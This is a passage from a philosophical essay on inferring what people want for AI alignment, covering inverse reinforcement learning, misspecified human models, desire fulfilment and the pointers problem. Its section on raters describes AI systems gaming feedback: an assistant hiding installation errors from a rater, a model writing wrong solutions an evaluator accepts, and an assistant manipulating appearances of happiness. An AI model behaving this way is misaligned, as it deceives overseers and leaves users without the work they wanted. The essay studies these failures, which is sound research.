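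Another reply is that we can build the many biases psychologists have identified into the planner, as Evans and colleagues did with temptation. This avoids the theorem by allowing only a few kinds of planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) is a recent example. It gives inequalities that an agent's choices satisfy if and only if they are consistent with maximising utility minus the cost of attention. The inequalities give a range of possible utilities and attention costs. Some choices would violate them, so the assumption rules out some behaviour. But an agent that efficiently minimised a utility function would also satisfy them, because it would be maximising the negative of that function.

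*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses bias in the human judgements of a language model's answers that are used to train it. Earlier methods gave less weight to every judgement made in a situation that invites bias. The new method varies the assumed level of rationality from one judgement to the next, so it need not discard the judgements of people who avoided the bias. This seems an improvement, but someone still has to decide what counts as a bias.

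Even a fully known bias can leave us unsure what a person wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example about a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30, and going home has a reward of 0. The agent divides a reward by 2 if it is one step away and by 3 if it is two steps away. At the start, joining and exercising is worth

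−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so she joins. Once she is a member, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

so she goes home. An observer who knew all these numbers would still have to decide whether her first or her second preference is the one to respect. Skalse and Abate also prove that the observer generally couldn't recover enough of the reward function to identify the best policy, even knowing exactly how she discounts the future.

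The theorem covers only what we can learn from a policy, so it doesn't rule out learning more from evidence about the brain. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that his hand is probably stronger. She would call in either case, but if we could read the procedure she follows, we could see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above a half or below it.

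This would escape the theorem, but, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, only if we know that the quantity we found in Alice's brain is an estimate of her chance of winning. To know that, we need a theory of what gives brain states their content, such as Papineau's or Lewis's. So when we use evidence about her brain, we still need an assumption, but it is about content instead of rationality.

### Models that are nearly right

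In practice, people who design these algorithms always assume something about how people plan. The usual assumption, the noisy-choice formula, is roughly right for most people most of the time, so it matters how wrong it can be before the inferred rewards become useless.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before an algorithm with unlimited data makes wrong inferences about what she wants. The model of a perfect maximiser allows no departures. An algorithm that uses the noisy-choice formula will still identify the best acts if the person takes every act occasionally and the best one most often, however odd her other choices are. But this condition fails for someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. And if we want the algorithm to rank all policies correctly, not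 just find the best, the formula can be wrong only about the noise level.

A second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), considers models that are only slightly wrong. It measures the error in a reward function on a scale from 0, where the function ranks all policies correctly, to 1, where it ranks them in reverse. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, the error can be as large as 0.5. The same is true if the algorithm is slightly wrong about what the agent's actions lead to.

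We can see why by returning to Joan on the sofa, who can read (worth 5) or walk to the kitchen for chocolate (worth 10). Suppose her discount factor is really 0.89, so that the walk is worth 8.9 overall, but the algorithm assumes 0.9. One reward function that fits her choices gives the walk −900.1 and the chocolate 1,010 (and the apple 1,004):

- with the assumed factor, the walk is worth −900.1 + 0.9 × 1,010 = 8.9
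- with her real factor, it is worth −900.1 + 0.89 × 1,010 = −1.2

An assistant that learned this reward function and later found out her real discount factor would conclude that she should stay and read. The example relies on huge rewards that nearly cancel out, which few people would find plausible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyse the worst case, where one such counterexample is enough, and that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem. But ruling them out requires prior knowledge of what people want.

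Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also proved that a tiny bias can cause a huge error, but only by constructing a bias that affected exactly the acts in the data. They then assumed, roughly, that as the reward for something rises, an act that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the average difference between the real policy and the assumed one, so better models of people would guarantee better estimates of what they want. In simulated grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward, and the same was true with data from human players.

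Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true. The condition about rising rewards also doesn't rule out someone who reliably picks the worst option. The assumed policy would then be far from the person's real one, and the bound would allow a correspondingly large error.

In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), treating a biased person as a noisy maximiser made the inferred rewards much worse. Assuming the right type of bias often improved them a lot, even if the assumed strength was wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people who are slightly mistaken about their goal or more random than the algorithm assumes. It shows that if some reward function close to the real one would explain their behaviour, the inferred reward works about as well in new environments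 as the people do.

These results are encouraging if we already have good reason to think a model of planning is nearly right. They can't provide that reason, because we can't tell whether a reward function "close to the real one" explains Joan's behaviour without knowing what she really wants.

### Normative assumptions and charity

Normative assumptions serve much the same purpose as Lewis's and Davidson's principle of charity, since both stop an interpreter from fitting almost any desire to the same behaviour. They are also similar in content. Lewis's presumption against a basic desire for a saucer of mud limits the reward function, and his requirement that Karl's acts make sense given his beliefs and desires limits the planner.

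But the philosophers' interpreters assume that the agent acts fairly sensibly. The observer who swaps tea and coffee in Joan's beliefs and desires still assumes that she does what she believes will get her the drink she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's algorithm also allows the explanation that she wants tea, knows where it is, and goes to the coffee because she is bad at acting on her desires. Her beliefs are part of the planner, so interpreting them charitably would rule out only some of the possible explanations.

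Lewis's interpreter also has far more evidence, because he knows every physical fact about Karl. Armstrong and Mindermann's algorithm has only the policy and the environment. They call their result an instance of David Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is", but this overstates the result. What Joan wants is a fact about her psychology, whether or not she ought to want it. The theorem shows that this fact doesn't follow from her behaviour, but leaves open whether it follows from her behaviour together with facts about her brain and history.

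For Lewis, charity is part of what it means to have desires. A state that regularly made people avoid salad would not be a desire for salad, so the second row of the cake table doesn't describe a possible kind of person. An engineer who accepts this can discard the flipped account of Joan. But charity is a rough principle about what people generally want, and the engineer may need to know whether Joan wants one particular slice of cake. If she has been on a diet for a month, eating the cake may be what she wants or a lapse, and either would be normal.

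## What exactly would fulfil a human value, and can a learned reward capture it?

Even if an engineer has found the right account of how Joan plans, and knows that she wanted the cake, a system that will act for her still needs a criterion for exactly what would fulfil her desires. The standard view, which Whyte shared, is that a desire that p is fulfilled if and only if p is true. If Joan wants Sam to have chocolate, her desire is fulfilled in every possible situation where Sam has chocolate, and in no others. Philosophers have raised two problems for this view, both of which also arise in practice for a system that acts on the desires it infers.

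### The wrong way to end a quarrel

Baumann gives the example of Mary, who wants the quarrel between her friends to end. If someone shot both friends, the quarrel would be over, but Mary would not have got what she wanted. Fara (2012), in *Specifying Desires*, calls this the problem of underspecification. In Fara's example, Fiona wants to catch a fish, but her desire would be fulfilled only by an edible fish big enough for a meal, not by a poisoned minnow. So "Fiona wants to catch a fish" can be true even though she could catch a fish without fulfilling any of her desires.

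A report of what someone wants can be true even if it leaves out part of what they want. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, consider the reply that such reports are useful but strictly false, as when a woman who lives just outside Paris tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. They test this reply by asking what happens when a listener objects. The woman has to admit that she doesn't live in Paris. But suppose Millie, eating a cookie, says that she wants some milk and adds that the milk in the fridge is spoiled. If someone told her that she doesn't want milk, because she wants *fresh* milk, she wouldn't have to take anything back.

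Grant and Phillips-Brown also argue from what Millie does, on the premise that people are disposed to do what they believe will fulfil their desires. Millie could easily walk to the fridge, and she believes the spoiled milk is the only milk she can get, but she doesn't drink it. They conclude that she has no desire that just any milk would fulfil. This argument doesn't rely on intuitions about who has got what they wanted, which philosophers dispute. But an observer could also suppose that any milk would fulfil her desire, and that she doesn't drink it because she has a stronger desire not to be ill. Making the spoiled milk harmless would not settle the question, because she might also want to avoid the taste.

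Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, defends the standard view with the case of Jamie, who says he wants a Persian rug. He means one for his living room, but his mother gives him one that hangs on a wall. "A Persian rug" can mean any Persian rug, or a particular rug or type of rug that the speaker has in mind. The context rules out the first reading, so the gift doesn't make true the proposition that Jamie wanted to be true, and the standard view correctly implies that his desire is unfulfilled.

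This works as long as Jamie has the right sort of rug in mind. But he would also reject a stolen rug, or one that gave his family a fatal skin disease, and he may never have thought of either. Farokhi Kakesh accepts that one could go on asking Jamie about such cases indefinitely. It seems simpler to say that p is the whole content of the desire, and that "I want a Persian rug" states only part of it. We can then keep the standard view, but we can no longer determine p from what Jamie says.

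Working out the rest of p is most of the task for a system that acts on an inferred want. Mary's behaviour towards quarrels would not help much, since she has presumably never had to decide whether to settle one with a gun. Her other wants are more useful. Almost everything she does for her friends suggests that she wants them alive, so a system that considered all her wants together would not shoot them. This gives less protection against milder methods, such as forging an apology from one friend to the other, because Mary may never have done anything that shows whether she would mind. The system can ask her about the method it is about to use, even though it can't ask about every possible one.

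### Wants that have lapsed

Tom wants to eat, then stops being hungry and goes to bed. On the standard view, his desire was frustrated because he didn't eat. If he had eaten anyway, to avoid offending his host, it would have been fulfilled. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley think both verdicts are plainly wrong. They give every desire two contents, an object and a condition that must hold for the desire to be either fulfilled or frustrated. As Shaw explains, they hold that Tom's desire was conditional on his still having it, so it was cancelled when he stopped being hungry.

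Shaw and Farokhi Kakesh both think the puzzle comes from an ambiguity in "satisfied" and can be solved without giving the desire a second content. Shaw says we often call a desire to eat satisfied when it ends in the normal way, through eating and the processes that make us full. Tom's desire can't end that way once it has ended. Farokhi Kakesh appeals instead to felt satisfaction. Tom doesn't feel frustrated, because he no longer cares about eating, and we mistake this for a fact about his earlier desire. Similarly, a girl who wanted to become an actress and then forgot about it has a frustrated desire if she never becomes one, even though she doesn't mind.

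Farokhi Kakesh's solution keeps the definition of fulfilment simple, but it means we can't decide what to do for people just by asking which of their desires are unfulfilled. For example, nobody should wake Tom up to feed him. Farokhi Kakesh agrees, and holds that desires give no reason for action once they are past. Shaw's counterexample is Alice, who wanted David Bowie's "Heroes" played at her funeral. Her executor has some reason to play it, although she no longer wants anything. The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because Farokhi Kakesh is mainly thinking of people who have changed their minds, which Alice never did.

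A system therefore has to detect both whether a want has gone and why. Current training methods are poorly suited to either task. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the preferences used to train a language model date from when developers collected them and do not update automatically as people use the model.

How we count lapsed desires also affects what a system has reason to do. Suppose its designers penalise it for each of Tom's desires that ends up frustrated. If lapsed desires don't count as frustrated, it can avoid a penalty by spoiling his appetite, which may be easier than cooking. Tom would then lose his desire without satisfying it, like the fox whose sour grapes were a counterexample to Russell's theory. If lapsed desires do count, the system has a reason to make him eat when he isn't hungry. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the more general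 point that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences while shaping what they come to want.

### The pointers problem

People also want things they can't observe directly. Joan wants Sam to be happy, not just to look happy when she is in the room. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that most human values concern such things, and that this is the main conceptual obstacle to building AI systems that do what people want.

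Wentworth represents a person as an ideal maximiser of expected utility whose model of the world is a network of causes and effects. She observes a few of the variables in this model, such as the light reaching her eyes, and infers the rest, including trees, cars and other people's moods. Her utility, u, depends mostly on the inferred variables, X. Since she may never learn their true values, her choices depend on an estimate:

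- what she cares about: u(X)
- what guides her choices: E[u(X) | what she has observed]

A system that learns from Joan's choices or ratings gets evidence about her estimate of how well her values are fulfilled. Suppose she assigns a utility of 1 to Sam being happy and 0 to him being unhappy. She thinks he is happy with probability 0.9 if he smiles at her and 0.2 if he doesn't. Her household assistant can either invite an old friend of Sam's or privately persuade Sam to smile whenever Joan is there, and she won't know which it did.

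| What the assistant does | Chance that Sam is happy | Chance that he smiles at Joan | Joan's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites the friend | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725 |
| Persuades Sam to smile | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 |

The visit is much more likely to make Sam happy, but an assistant that maximises Joan's estimate will persuade him to smile instead. In Wentworth's own example, someone ranks pictures of possible worlds, and the system infers that she objects to mass killings only when they appear in the news.

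If we instead tell the assistant to aim at Sam's happiness itself, it faces the pointers problem. "Happiness" is a variable in Joan's model, and the assistant has to find what corresponds to it in its own. The assistant might predict what Sam will do from his hormone levels, his sleep and what he says about his life as a whole, without any single variable for happiness. Suppose Sam is cheerful from day to day but thinks his life has gone badly. He would count as happy under some combinations of the assistant's variables and not under others. If cheerfulness and contentment with life have gone together in everyone Joan has known, the assistant can't tell from her behaviour which of them she cares about.

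The problem remains if Joan ranks the assistant's possible actions instead of their results. She can't foresee everything an action would lead to, and some actions may involve things her model has no place for, just as a premodern person's model would have had no place for genetic engineering.

Some variables in a person's model of the world correspond to nothing real. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, an assistant can either use her model and act on false beliefs, or use its own model, which contains no ghosts. A reader replying to Wentworth's post argues that the assistant should adopt the person's beliefs along with her values, because she would have no reason to trust plans based on beliefs she rejects. The reader adds that these should be the beliefs she would endorse on reflection, since people's actual beliefs are often badly wrong. This seems sensible, but finding out what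 she would endorse is a further problem of interpretation.

Wentworth is more hopeful about trees. Even an alien's model of the Earth would probably represent the pattern that trees share, because examining one tree helps predict what others will be like. This argument is close to Lewis's preference for natural properties and has a similar limit. Day-to-day cheerfulness and contentment with one's life are both real patterns that help predict what people do, so usefulness for prediction doesn't settle which Joan wants for Sam.

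### What raters cannot see

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of answers, an algorithm fits a reward function to their comparisons, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that score highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the raters see only part of what a system did.

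Suppose a rater compares whole sequences of events, and her choices follow the noisy-choice formula. If she sees everything that happened, unlimited comparisons reveal how much more one sequence is worth to her than another, which is enough to identify the best policy. If she sees only part, she judges by the average value of the sequences she thinks could have produced what she saw. The usual algorithm ignores this difference, so it learns how good events look to her and trains the system to maximise that.

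In one example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. The assistant can skip one of the installations, attempt it normally, or attempt it with error messages suppressed. If that installation doesn't appear in the log, the assistant may have skipped it, or it may have failed and hidden the failure. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer this log to one with an error message, so the assistant learns to suppress error messages. In simulations, the assistant stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of rater suspicion the theory predicted.

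A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. If she takes silence in the log to mean that the assistant did nothing, the assistant will fill the log with details she doesn't want, to show that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that, if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, at least one of these problems must occur whenever partial observation makes training favour the wrong policy. Suppose the policy with the best ratings isn't really the best one, and the policy that is really best doesn't get the best ratings. Compared with the second policy, the first must inflate its rating by making the rater overestimate it more, or lose real value while making her underestimate it less, or both.

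Experiments have also found that approval can rise without an improvement in quality. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a language model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80 per cent of its answers received the top rating of 5, an increase of 48 per cent. On one benchmark, the model also used more of four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The experiment counted misleading language rather than wrong answers, so it is only indirect evidence about correctness.

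*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) measured correctness directly. A language model solved reasoning problems, and an AI evaluator without the answers judged its solutions by responding to questions about them. Accuracy rose considerably at first. When the researchers kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, it fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Including the correct answers for 10 per cent of the problems, or even 1 per cent, prevented the collapse. No human judged the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how easily people are fooled. However, Lang and colleagues cite other work in which similar deception emerged when human evaluators had limited time.

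Software with a hidden error affects the rater much as the imitation cherries affected Joan. Both please someone who can't tell them from what she wanted, and both reinforce the act that produced them. Whyte's remedy was to improve the agent's perception, and the counterpart here is to show raters more of what happened. This works better for raters, because sharpening Joan's palate might have changed which cherries she wanted, whereas someone who sees the missing error message will still want working software. But the parallel fails in two ways. The reinforcement makes the system's act more likely, not the rater's, so it doesn't show what the rater is inclined to pursue. And the cherry seller's imitations stay the same, while training keeps adjusting the system toward whatever the evaluator will accept, so the deception can become more convincing over time.

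When raters can't see more, an algorithm might instead allow for what they believe. If it knew what the rater would conclude from each log, it could credit her approval to the events she thought had happened, rather than to the events that had. Lang and colleagues tried this in four cases with a simulated rater. An algorithm that ignored her beliefs never found the best policy, while one that took them into account found it in three of the four. (They attribute one of the three successes to luck.)

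The failure was due to missing information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks them equally likely and the average is 10. Both could be worth 10, or success without suppression could be worth 0 and success with it 20. A system that learned the second pair of values would suppress errors even if it modelled the rater's beliefs perfectly. Where there is no such ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a small mistake about her beliefs leads to only a small mistake about what she values.

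### Are preferences the right target?

Better observation and better models of belief would help a system estimate what people prefer, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong thing to aim at. They reject what they call preferentism, the view that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences and that rational agents maximise expected utility. Preferentists also hold that an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences or, if it serves many people, their combined preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the practice of using preferences in place of values to the economic theory of revealed preference.

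One objection is that preferences don't reveal most of the values and reasons from which people construct them. If Joan prefers one novel to another, we don't know whether she finds it funnier or more truthful, so we can't predict what she will think of a third. Preferences may also be incomplete. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom may neither prefer one option nor regard them as equally good. A utility function that gives each option a single number can't represent this. Preferences also change, so it is unclear which ones a long-term assistant should satisfy.

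Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that when developers ask a rater how well an answer follows the instructions, she judges whether it is good *of its kind*, not whether it is good for her overall. A reward function fitted to such judgements can be a reasonable guide within that task, but it doesn't represent her preferences outside it. Some ratings may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the whole scale, and suggests that raters may not really care about routine facts and standard greetings.

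Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards suited to each system's social role, such as that of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake would negotiate and agree on these standards. They could forbid shooting Mary's friends or forging their apologies, whatever the system had inferred about her. *Position* (2026) also rejects preferentism but doubts this remedy, because people with bad values might negotiate bad standards.

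Defenders of preference-based methods can reply that preferences are evidence of values and need not be identical to them. IEAI (2026), a research brief from a Munich institute for AI ethics, gives this rationale. For example, a preference for models that explain their decisions can point to the value of explainability. The evidence is better if the learner takes into account what raters believed, as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes. In an example it discusses, a rater approved of a simulated robot hand that was only in front of a ball. If the rater thought the hand was holding the ball, the approval is good evidence that the rater wanted it to hold the ball, and no evidence that the rater wanted it to be merely in front of the ball.

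Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for limited tasks, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to weigh one value against another. The dispute is mainly about assistants that help someone with many things over a long time. A defender of learned rewards could try to capture more of that person's values by describing outcomes more finely, so that keeping a promise and getting the same result by breaking it count as different outcomes. But a list of preferences between entire histories of the world would be enormous and, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, would give little guidance about new choices.

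They seem right that an assistant of this kind needs a target other than its user's current preferences. It would still have to infer what the user wants because, as they note, judging whether an act is helpful requires estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. An assistant that met every agreed standard would not forge an apology, but it would still have to work out whether Mary wanted her friends reconciled or only wanted them to stop arguing in front of her.
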